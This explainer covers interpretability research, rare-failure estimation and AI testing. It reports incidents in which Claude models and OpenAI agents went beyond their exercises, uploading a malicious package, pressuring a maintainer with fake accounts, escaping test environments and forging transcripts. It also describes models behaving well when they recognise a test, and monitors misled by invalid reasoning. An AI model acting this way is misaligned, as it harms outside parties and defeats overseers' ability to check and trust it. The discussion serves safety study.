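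Even a complete explanation of how a system works doesn't make all its behavior predictable. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the engineers of IBM's chess program Deep Blue could say what every number in it meant. They still couldn't predict its moves without running it; otherwise, they could have beaten Garry Kasparov themselves. But they could be sure it would only ever play chess, and nobody can set a limit like that for a language model.

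### Fixing a symptom

As Amodei notes, developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, only by trying prompts until one works. They usually search for such prompts and train the model to refuse them. But *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports that a model that resists the prompts found by one search method often remains vulnerable to those found by another.

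Researchers who know what causes a model's error might be able to fix it by changing that cause. In one harmless case, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that researchers at the independent lab Transluce looked at which activations were strongest on the word "bigger". Some were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

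A developer who saw only the wrong answer might have trained the model on thousands of decimal comparisons. That could have corrected the comparisons while the confusion with dates kept causing mistakes elsewhere. Suppressing the activations is also an incomplete fix, because the model needs them for questions that are about dates.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, and each use fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is

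(1 − p)^10,000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. With a billion uses a day, there could be up to 300,000 failures a day at that limit.

The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which equals three days of real use. Nobody would run that many tests to check for bad stacking plans, but one failure a day is far too many if the failure could kill many people.

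The calculation also depends on the tests resembling real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on 5% of those, it will fail 500,000 times a day even though it never failed in testing.

Testing each request once hides another kind of rare failure, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They first took each model's single most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. These are the shares of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

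| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, so some of these figures may be too high. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that.

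### Predicting rare failures without a mechanism

Developers don't always need 10,000 samples to measure a rare failure. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a direction to its activations that makes refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × p(answer) / q(answer)]

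Here p is the answer's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the unsafe one. If 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is 100 / 500 / 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably have produced no harmful ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. But the researchers found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

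Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures on requests that nobody had tested. They estimated how likely each request in a test set was to produce a harmful answer, and looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of requests. It roughly followed

−ln p_max = k / n^c

where n is the number of requests, and k and c are constants fitted to the ten riskiest. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 6 in a million (−ln p = 12), and the riskiest of 1,000 has about 1.2 in 10,000 (−ln p = 9). Each tenfold increase then multiplies −ln p by 0.75. For 100,000 requests it would be about 5.1, so the riskiest would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

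Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This is a counterexample to the third step of the argument, because the method predicts untested cases without an explanation of the model's mechanism. But it works only if the new requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and the third step matters most when they come from a different source.

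### Estimating failures from the inside

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often rare failures occur from a model's internals. Two of its researchers, Wu and Hilton, set up a simplified version of the problem. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, to transformers with one, two or four layers. They chose target tokens that the model would rank first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion runs, but each estimation method could use only about 65,000, too few to see most of the targets even once.

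One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare output splits the activations just before the output into two parts and recombines them across runs, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the model ranks a token first only if both parts have unusual values, and each part does so once in 10,000 runs. If the parts are independent, the token ranks first once in 100 million runs, and the method can estimate that rate even if it never happens in the runs. The estimate is wrong if the parts are not independent. The true rate is 1 in 10,000 if the unusual values always occur together, and zero if they never do.

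This method beat plain sampling, but methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did even better. The researchers still see more long-term promise in examining the model's internals, because a search has to find an input that triggers the failure, which is practically impossible in some cases. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate from a text. Finding a text that produces a given code is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that code will occur by treating the codes as random.

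Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improved on the internal method with one that works in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats, so that a chance of one in a million becomes six steps of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older method, which tends to overestimate the rarest events. But they also varied more, and a developer worried about a catastrophe might prefer the older method's overestimates. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu used the same small transformers and warn that their estimates are not safety guarantees.

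The Center's best results come from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the output of a random network with four hidden layers would exceed a threshold. For events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, their typical error was under 30%. Their method used about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples, which would almost always miss events that rare. They could also train a small network on such estimates instead of on examples. In principle, a developer could use this to make a failure rarer without ever seeing it happen.

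The method has no good guarantees for trained networks. Nobody has yet used such an estimate to show that a large language model is safe, and going from one token in a four-layer model to a harmful plan in a leading model is a very large step.

### When a model can tell it's a test

More tests help only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that models can already tell when someone is evaluating them. Nanda also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought."

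If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only the tests it fails to recognise provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 90% of the 10,000 tests, the other 1,000 put an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate, which allows up to 3 million failures a day. If it recognises all 10,000, the tests give no upper limit.

*Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to forge convincing news from 2032, and a capable model might notice that the forged details don't fit together. With a good estimation method, testers could instead fill in the details at random, including the president's name. The method might then find three neurons that each check one detail, and show that the model would misbehave if all three were active at once. If each is active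 in one text out of 1,000, independently of the others, all three are active together in one text out of a billion. The method could therefore reveal the danger even if no test had triggered the bad behaviour.

No existing method can do this in a large model. The example does show why information from inside could help where extra tests wouldn't.

### Medicines, animals and people

People rely on many things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Blind people trust guide dogs to lead them through traffic, though nobody can trace how a dog's brain makes its decisions. Employers trust staff with large sums without being able to read their thoughts. If trials, training and track records are enough in these cases, it may seem unreasonable to demand more of AI.

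Medicine shows what it takes to use a drug without knowing how it works. Regulators limit who can take a new drug and at what dose, and they keep collecting reports of harm after approving it. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children because nobody had properly tested it for use in pregnancy. The comparison only partly fits language models, which have countless uses rather than a few intended ones. A developer may also replace a model within months, while a drug keeps the same formula for decades, and a model might behave differently in a test, which a drug can't do.

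The comparison with guide dogs is weaker because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a dog can and can't do. A new language model may have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked, such as writing computer viruses, while dogs' abilities change little from one generation to the next.

The comparison with employees partly supports Amodei. Employers know a lot about what people want because they are people themselves, yet they still run audits and divide duties between employees because some employees steal. Amodei writes that asking a deceptive model about its intentions is a bit like trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

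### The objection from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone could trace a large model's reasoning through its parts. They think AI researchers should study larger patterns instead, as meteorologists do without following every molecule in the air, and as psychologists do without adding up neurons to explain a decision.

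They also argue that a person probably couldn't hold in mind a full explanation of a model whose weights fill a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They add that past attempts to explain models have had poor results. In 2023, for example, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

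The argument about size is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model, but a less convincing one to explaining a single behaviour. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines has only a few steps, and like the one for brackets, it predicted unusual mistakes. An explanation that describes the model's computation can show where that computation goes wrong, whereas a description of what the model usually does leaves out unusual cases.

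Weather forecasting isn't a clear counterexample either. Forecasters don't track individual molecules, but they have equations for how pressure, temperature and wind affect each other, and can use them to work out what would happen if one of those conditions changed. By the definition used here, that is a mechanistic explanation on a larger scale. Nobody has equations like these for language models. Forecasters also find out every day whether they were right, and the weather doesn't change because someone is measuring it.

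Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to keep looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Angell and colleagues used one such pattern to build their unsafe models, so the method can be useful even when nobody has traced the mechanism. But someone who knows only that a pattern makes refusals less likely doesn't know what else might stop the model from refusing.

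### The objection from reliability

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI systems highly reliable, and now rejects the idea. Its supporters point out that a deceptive model can pass ordinary tests by writing whatever its testers want to read. But Nanda thinks they hold interpretability to a lower standard than those tests. Interpretability tools also make errors and miss things, and proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception seems extremely hard. Researchers might have to understand 99% of the model, or 99.99%, and they couldn't easily tell whether they had understood enough.

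Nanda concludes that developers should use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what other methods miss. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of deceptive models get past both, but if they miss the same models, the second check adds nothing. Interpretability is valuable mainly because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of tests based only on a model's output.

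Nanda's objection is the strongest, but it doesn't refute most of the original argument. Nanda agrees that outside tests can't rule out deception, but doubts that interpretability can either. If both claims are right, developers have no highly reliable way to check very capable models for deception. Nanda accepts this for superintelligent systems but is more hopeful about the less powerful ones that would come first.

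### Anthropic's 2027 goal

Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of December 2026, Anthropic looks very unlikely to meet that goal on time. Researchers can still explain only a small part of what any leading model does, and Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

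The goal was to detect problems, which may take much less understanding than a full explanation. It is hard to tell how close researchers are to that goal, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant a flaw and see whether others find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.

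Amodei also bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts hold, these systems would arrive years before the tools for checking them. His proposals include more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China to gain time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in interpretability because it hopes to sell explainable models, but that doesn't affect the calculations about rare failures.

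### Why an unexplained stack of eggs matters

GPT-4's stacking plan was harmless, and a bad plan would probably have done no worse than break a laptop. Stacking matters here as an example of an ability that appeared without anyone being able to explain how it worked or say where it would fail.

Someone who doesn't know how a model plans stacks has to guess which tests matter. Suppose a warehouse manager wants to use a model to plan stacks of five objects, each of a different type, chosen from 20 types. There are 1,860,480 possible orders, so 10,000 tests would cover about half of one percent of them. If the manager knew that the model used a rule such as "flat things go low", a few dozen tests with heavy or flexible flat objects would probably reveal the worst failures. If the manager knew that the model instead simulated the scene but left out rolling, the manager would test round objects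 on a slope.

An easier option for the warehouse is to run every plan through a physics simulator and reject those whose stacks fall. When people can easily check each answer, how the model produced it hardly matters. But no simulator can check whether the right wording would get a model to help someone make a weapon, or whether the model would behave differently once it inferred that the tests were over.

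## What has looking inside models done for safety, and what should research aim for?

Developers already use tools that read or change a model's activations to look for dangerous behaviour, although none of these tools explains a whole model. The tools have helped to uncover some real problems. It is harder to tell how much they contributed, because the researchers usually had other evidence too, and in the most serious recent cases nobody knows the right answer to check the tools' results against.

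### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to test whether others find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described such a test in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was trained on invented documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes, and it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It had also learned not to admit its objective.

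Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so access to the weights may not explain why the other teams succeeded. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tested the model's behaviour and searched the data, which contained the invented documents. If a model developed an unwanted aim by itself, its training data probably wouldn't include a description of that aim.

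Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in prose, may make auditors less dependent on its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents given these autoencoders outperformed the baselines when investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, and could succeed without the training data.

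Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its output. Because such descriptions can include false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used independent methods, which supported this finding.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and then chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted a multiple of it during the tests. With its awareness partly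 suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Test awareness may have been hiding the misbehaviour, but subtracting v also weakens anything that overlaps with it, which could itself cause the model to misbehave. For example, if v has a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction for caution, subtracting 10 units of v also removes 3 units of caution. Subtracting random directions of the same size is a useful check, but subtracting a direction for caution that has nothing to do with tests would be a better one.

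Anthropic found side effects like this in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening a feature linked to awareness of gender bias also changed the model's age bias, and strong steering made the model worse at ordinary questions. Steering is therefore easier to justify in a test than as a permanent fix, because a tester can compare several directions and discard results that look like damage, while a side effect in a released model reaches every user. For Sonnet 4.5, even an ambiguous 8% was a useful warning not to rely on the 0%.

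### Probes as monitors

Companies already use probes in products. In January 2026, Anthropic described a system in which a probe that uses little compute checks Claude's activations in every conversation and sends suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier. The complete system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind, which developed similar probes for Gemini, found that existing probe designs performed poorly when the input was much longer than the texts they were trained on.

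A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals in a billion conversations. Suppose 10,000 of the billion are dangerous and the system catches 9,000 of them. Fewer than one in 50 refusals would then involve real danger, and 1,000 dangerous conversations would still get through. That may be acceptable when an error only means that a user has to rephrase a question, but it would be unworkable if a person had to investigate every alarm.

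Monitoring for deception is even harder than monitoring for misuse. To train a probe for misuse, people can collect thousands of requests that anyone would recognise as dangerous. Training a probe for deception requires examples in which a model's statements differ from what it internally represents, and somebody has to decide which examples those are.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

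Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows how difficult that decision can be. It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to find secret information on a practice target. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left it open.

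In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Meanwhile, it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic now regrets making "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude wrote.

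Researchers used interpretability tools to test whether the model's statements matched its internal state. Several experiments that didn't use the activations had already given reasons to doubt that they did. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each output from the incident out of context, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

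Anthropic also replayed the transcript with edited evidence. Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model settled on its plan. It took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time in both cases. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

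Anthropic examined the activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. The table gives the main results, each with an alternative explanation.

| What the tool found | How often | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens: words such as "perhaps" while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in matched text | The model was unsure about something else, such as whether its next step would work |
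| NLA: "this is real" during actions where Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation | 44 of 234 actions | The evidence looked real, but the model took it for a good copy |
| NLA: signs of rationalising when Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers | The model was writing an argument, and the NLA described the text |
| NLA: signs of rationalising when another model answered that it wouldn't attack a real target, then carried on | 10 of 210 answers | The NLA invented the motive |

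The "this is real" signals may not show that Mythos 5 believed its targets were real, although they look the most incriminating. The model was reading output from real systems, including a real payment page, so its activations could reflect how authentic the page looked even if the model still treated it as part of the exercise. A stronger test would be to suppress the signal and see whether the model attacked more often, or strengthen it and see whether the model stopped.

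The last row refers to an unreleased research model that had attacked systems unrelated to its task. As a check, Anthropic looked for the same signs in answers where that model accepted that the targets were real and stopped, and found no reliable ones. This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on how many answers were checked. If the check covered only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model didn't carry on, it would have found nothing about half the time even if the true rate was the same 10 in 210, since (200/210)¹⁵ is about 0.48.

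Anthropic says the results from looking inside Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The company trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience with them, but in this case those were the statements in doubt.

For a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, edited replays gave a clearer answer than any of these readings. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but appeared to treat the attack as permitted. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the share of replays with any action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The replays show which information the behaviour depended on, but not which parts of the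 model process that information.

### Two investigations from the outside

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs a model took action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

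Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) examines what these runs show about the model's alignment. It counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the question through the model's behaviour in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the situation as a simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

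That finding limits the value of reading the model's beliefs from its internals. If Mythos 5 may attack whether or not it represents its victims as real, even a perfect detector for that belief would predict attacks poorly. Researchers would need to find the mechanism by which the belief affects its decision to attack.

Invalid reasons can also mislead a monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on the earlier incidents, they missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real consequences. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught such behaviour. A probe on the model's activations can't be misled in quite the same way, although it can be wrong for other reasons.

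In a third case, investigators had no evidence from inside the models. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in their 91-page report. The agents had tried to tamper with the record, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small successful forgeries. The investigators also could not query the main model involved.

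Access to that model might not have been enough. Researchers can recompute activations by running a transcript through the model again, but a forged transcript would only give them activations for the forged text. To get reliable internal evidence, a developer would have to save readings while the agents work.

### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Cases like these have changed what some interpretability researchers want to work on, but the first large team to change its focus did so before they happened. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills, starts with simple methods, and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success is good evidence of progress toward the real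 goal.

The team had learned the value of such tests from its work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make the autoencoders copy activations more accurately with fewer features. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let researchers do. The team learned more from practical tasks, such as the one in which ordinary probes detected harmful prompts better than the autoencoders' features did.

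Nanda, Engels and colleagues expect partial understanding to keep producing useful results. They consider near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach, but don't rule out that it could work with more time. By their own standard, they should change their minds if a detailed explanation let someone do an important task that couldn't be done with simpler methods.

Some readers of the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone can see a use for them. The objection has some force, since Nanda's study of modular addition had no practical use but remains one of the clearest explanations of a network. The team does leave room for exploratory work, as long as researchers return regularly to a task that can show whether they are making progress.

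### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). It wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

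Google DeepMind's team had stressed that some of its earlier work had achieved little. The first reason Lindsey gives is that the need to look inside models is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more. The security incidents have also created demand for forensic work, since investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

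Going by the PyPI investigation, the new plan would look right if monitors based on activations started to catch attacks that text-based monitors missed, with few enough false alarms for people to check. If another year of incidents produces only more weak suggestions, the case for doing more basic research first will be stronger.

### The case for aiming at full explanations

The Alignment Research Center is taking the opposite approach. Its executive director, Paul Christiano, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that current safety methods may stop working as models become more capable. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they catch, but a model might learn to avoid being caught. Even if developers detected the problem, they might have no good way to fix it.

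The Center wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a model does well in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and train it to improve the predicted behavior. Suppose a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its training record would look perfect, but an explanation of that record would include the belief, so researchers could use it to predict what the model would do if the belief changed.

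This plan depends on two assumptions. One is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The other is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians discover surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Since an automatic search finds the behaviours of neural networks, the Center hopes that another automatic search can find the explanations. Christiano thinks this second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true.

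Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work itself. Including smaller benefits, the Center's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the whole reduction came from reaching the ambitious goals, reaching them would have to lower the risk by about four percentage points. One advantage of the work is that if the Center is wrong, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

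Goodfire is optimistic for a different reason. Cammarata blames the disappointing results of recent years on the turn to sparse autoencoders, and wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments at scale. Goodfire expects better tools to help detect scheming and flattery, and to show how further training has changed a model even when researchers don't know what to look for.

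The findings about readable neurons come from models whose weights anyone can download. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these findings apply to models with secret designs, though at least some of the findings probably do. In looped transformers, a description that fits a neuron on the first pass through its layer may not fit it on the third. Cammarata presents the neuron account as a working hypothesis, and it would be in doubt if accurate descriptions of neurons didn't help anyone predict what a model does on unusual prompts.

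The Alignment Research Center needs explanations that give correct predictions, even if people can't read them, while Goodfire needs explanations that people can read. Both disagree with Google DeepMind mainly about how quickly detailed understanding of models can improve. Neither has yet used such understanding to prevent a failure in a leading model.

### What this means for stacking eggs

Nobody urgently needs to know how a model stacks objects, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic are now less likely to find out. Anthropic's basic research could still touch on it. If the Alignment Research Center succeeds, its method should work on stacking without anyone studying stacking in particular. Goodfire's approach might let a small team with a few AI agents do such a study.

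Everyday abilities are also worth studying for safety because people can check the answers. With the cube problems, researchers know where the combined centre of mass lies and can use patching to test whether a model uses it. They could then have a natural language autoencoder describe the same activations and count how often the description was right. No one can look up whether Mythos 5 really doubted that it was in a simulation. The autoencoder's error rate on cube problems wouldn't carry over exactly to a model's beliefs about its surroundings, but it would help investigators judge how seriously to take a signal that appears in 44 of 234 actions.
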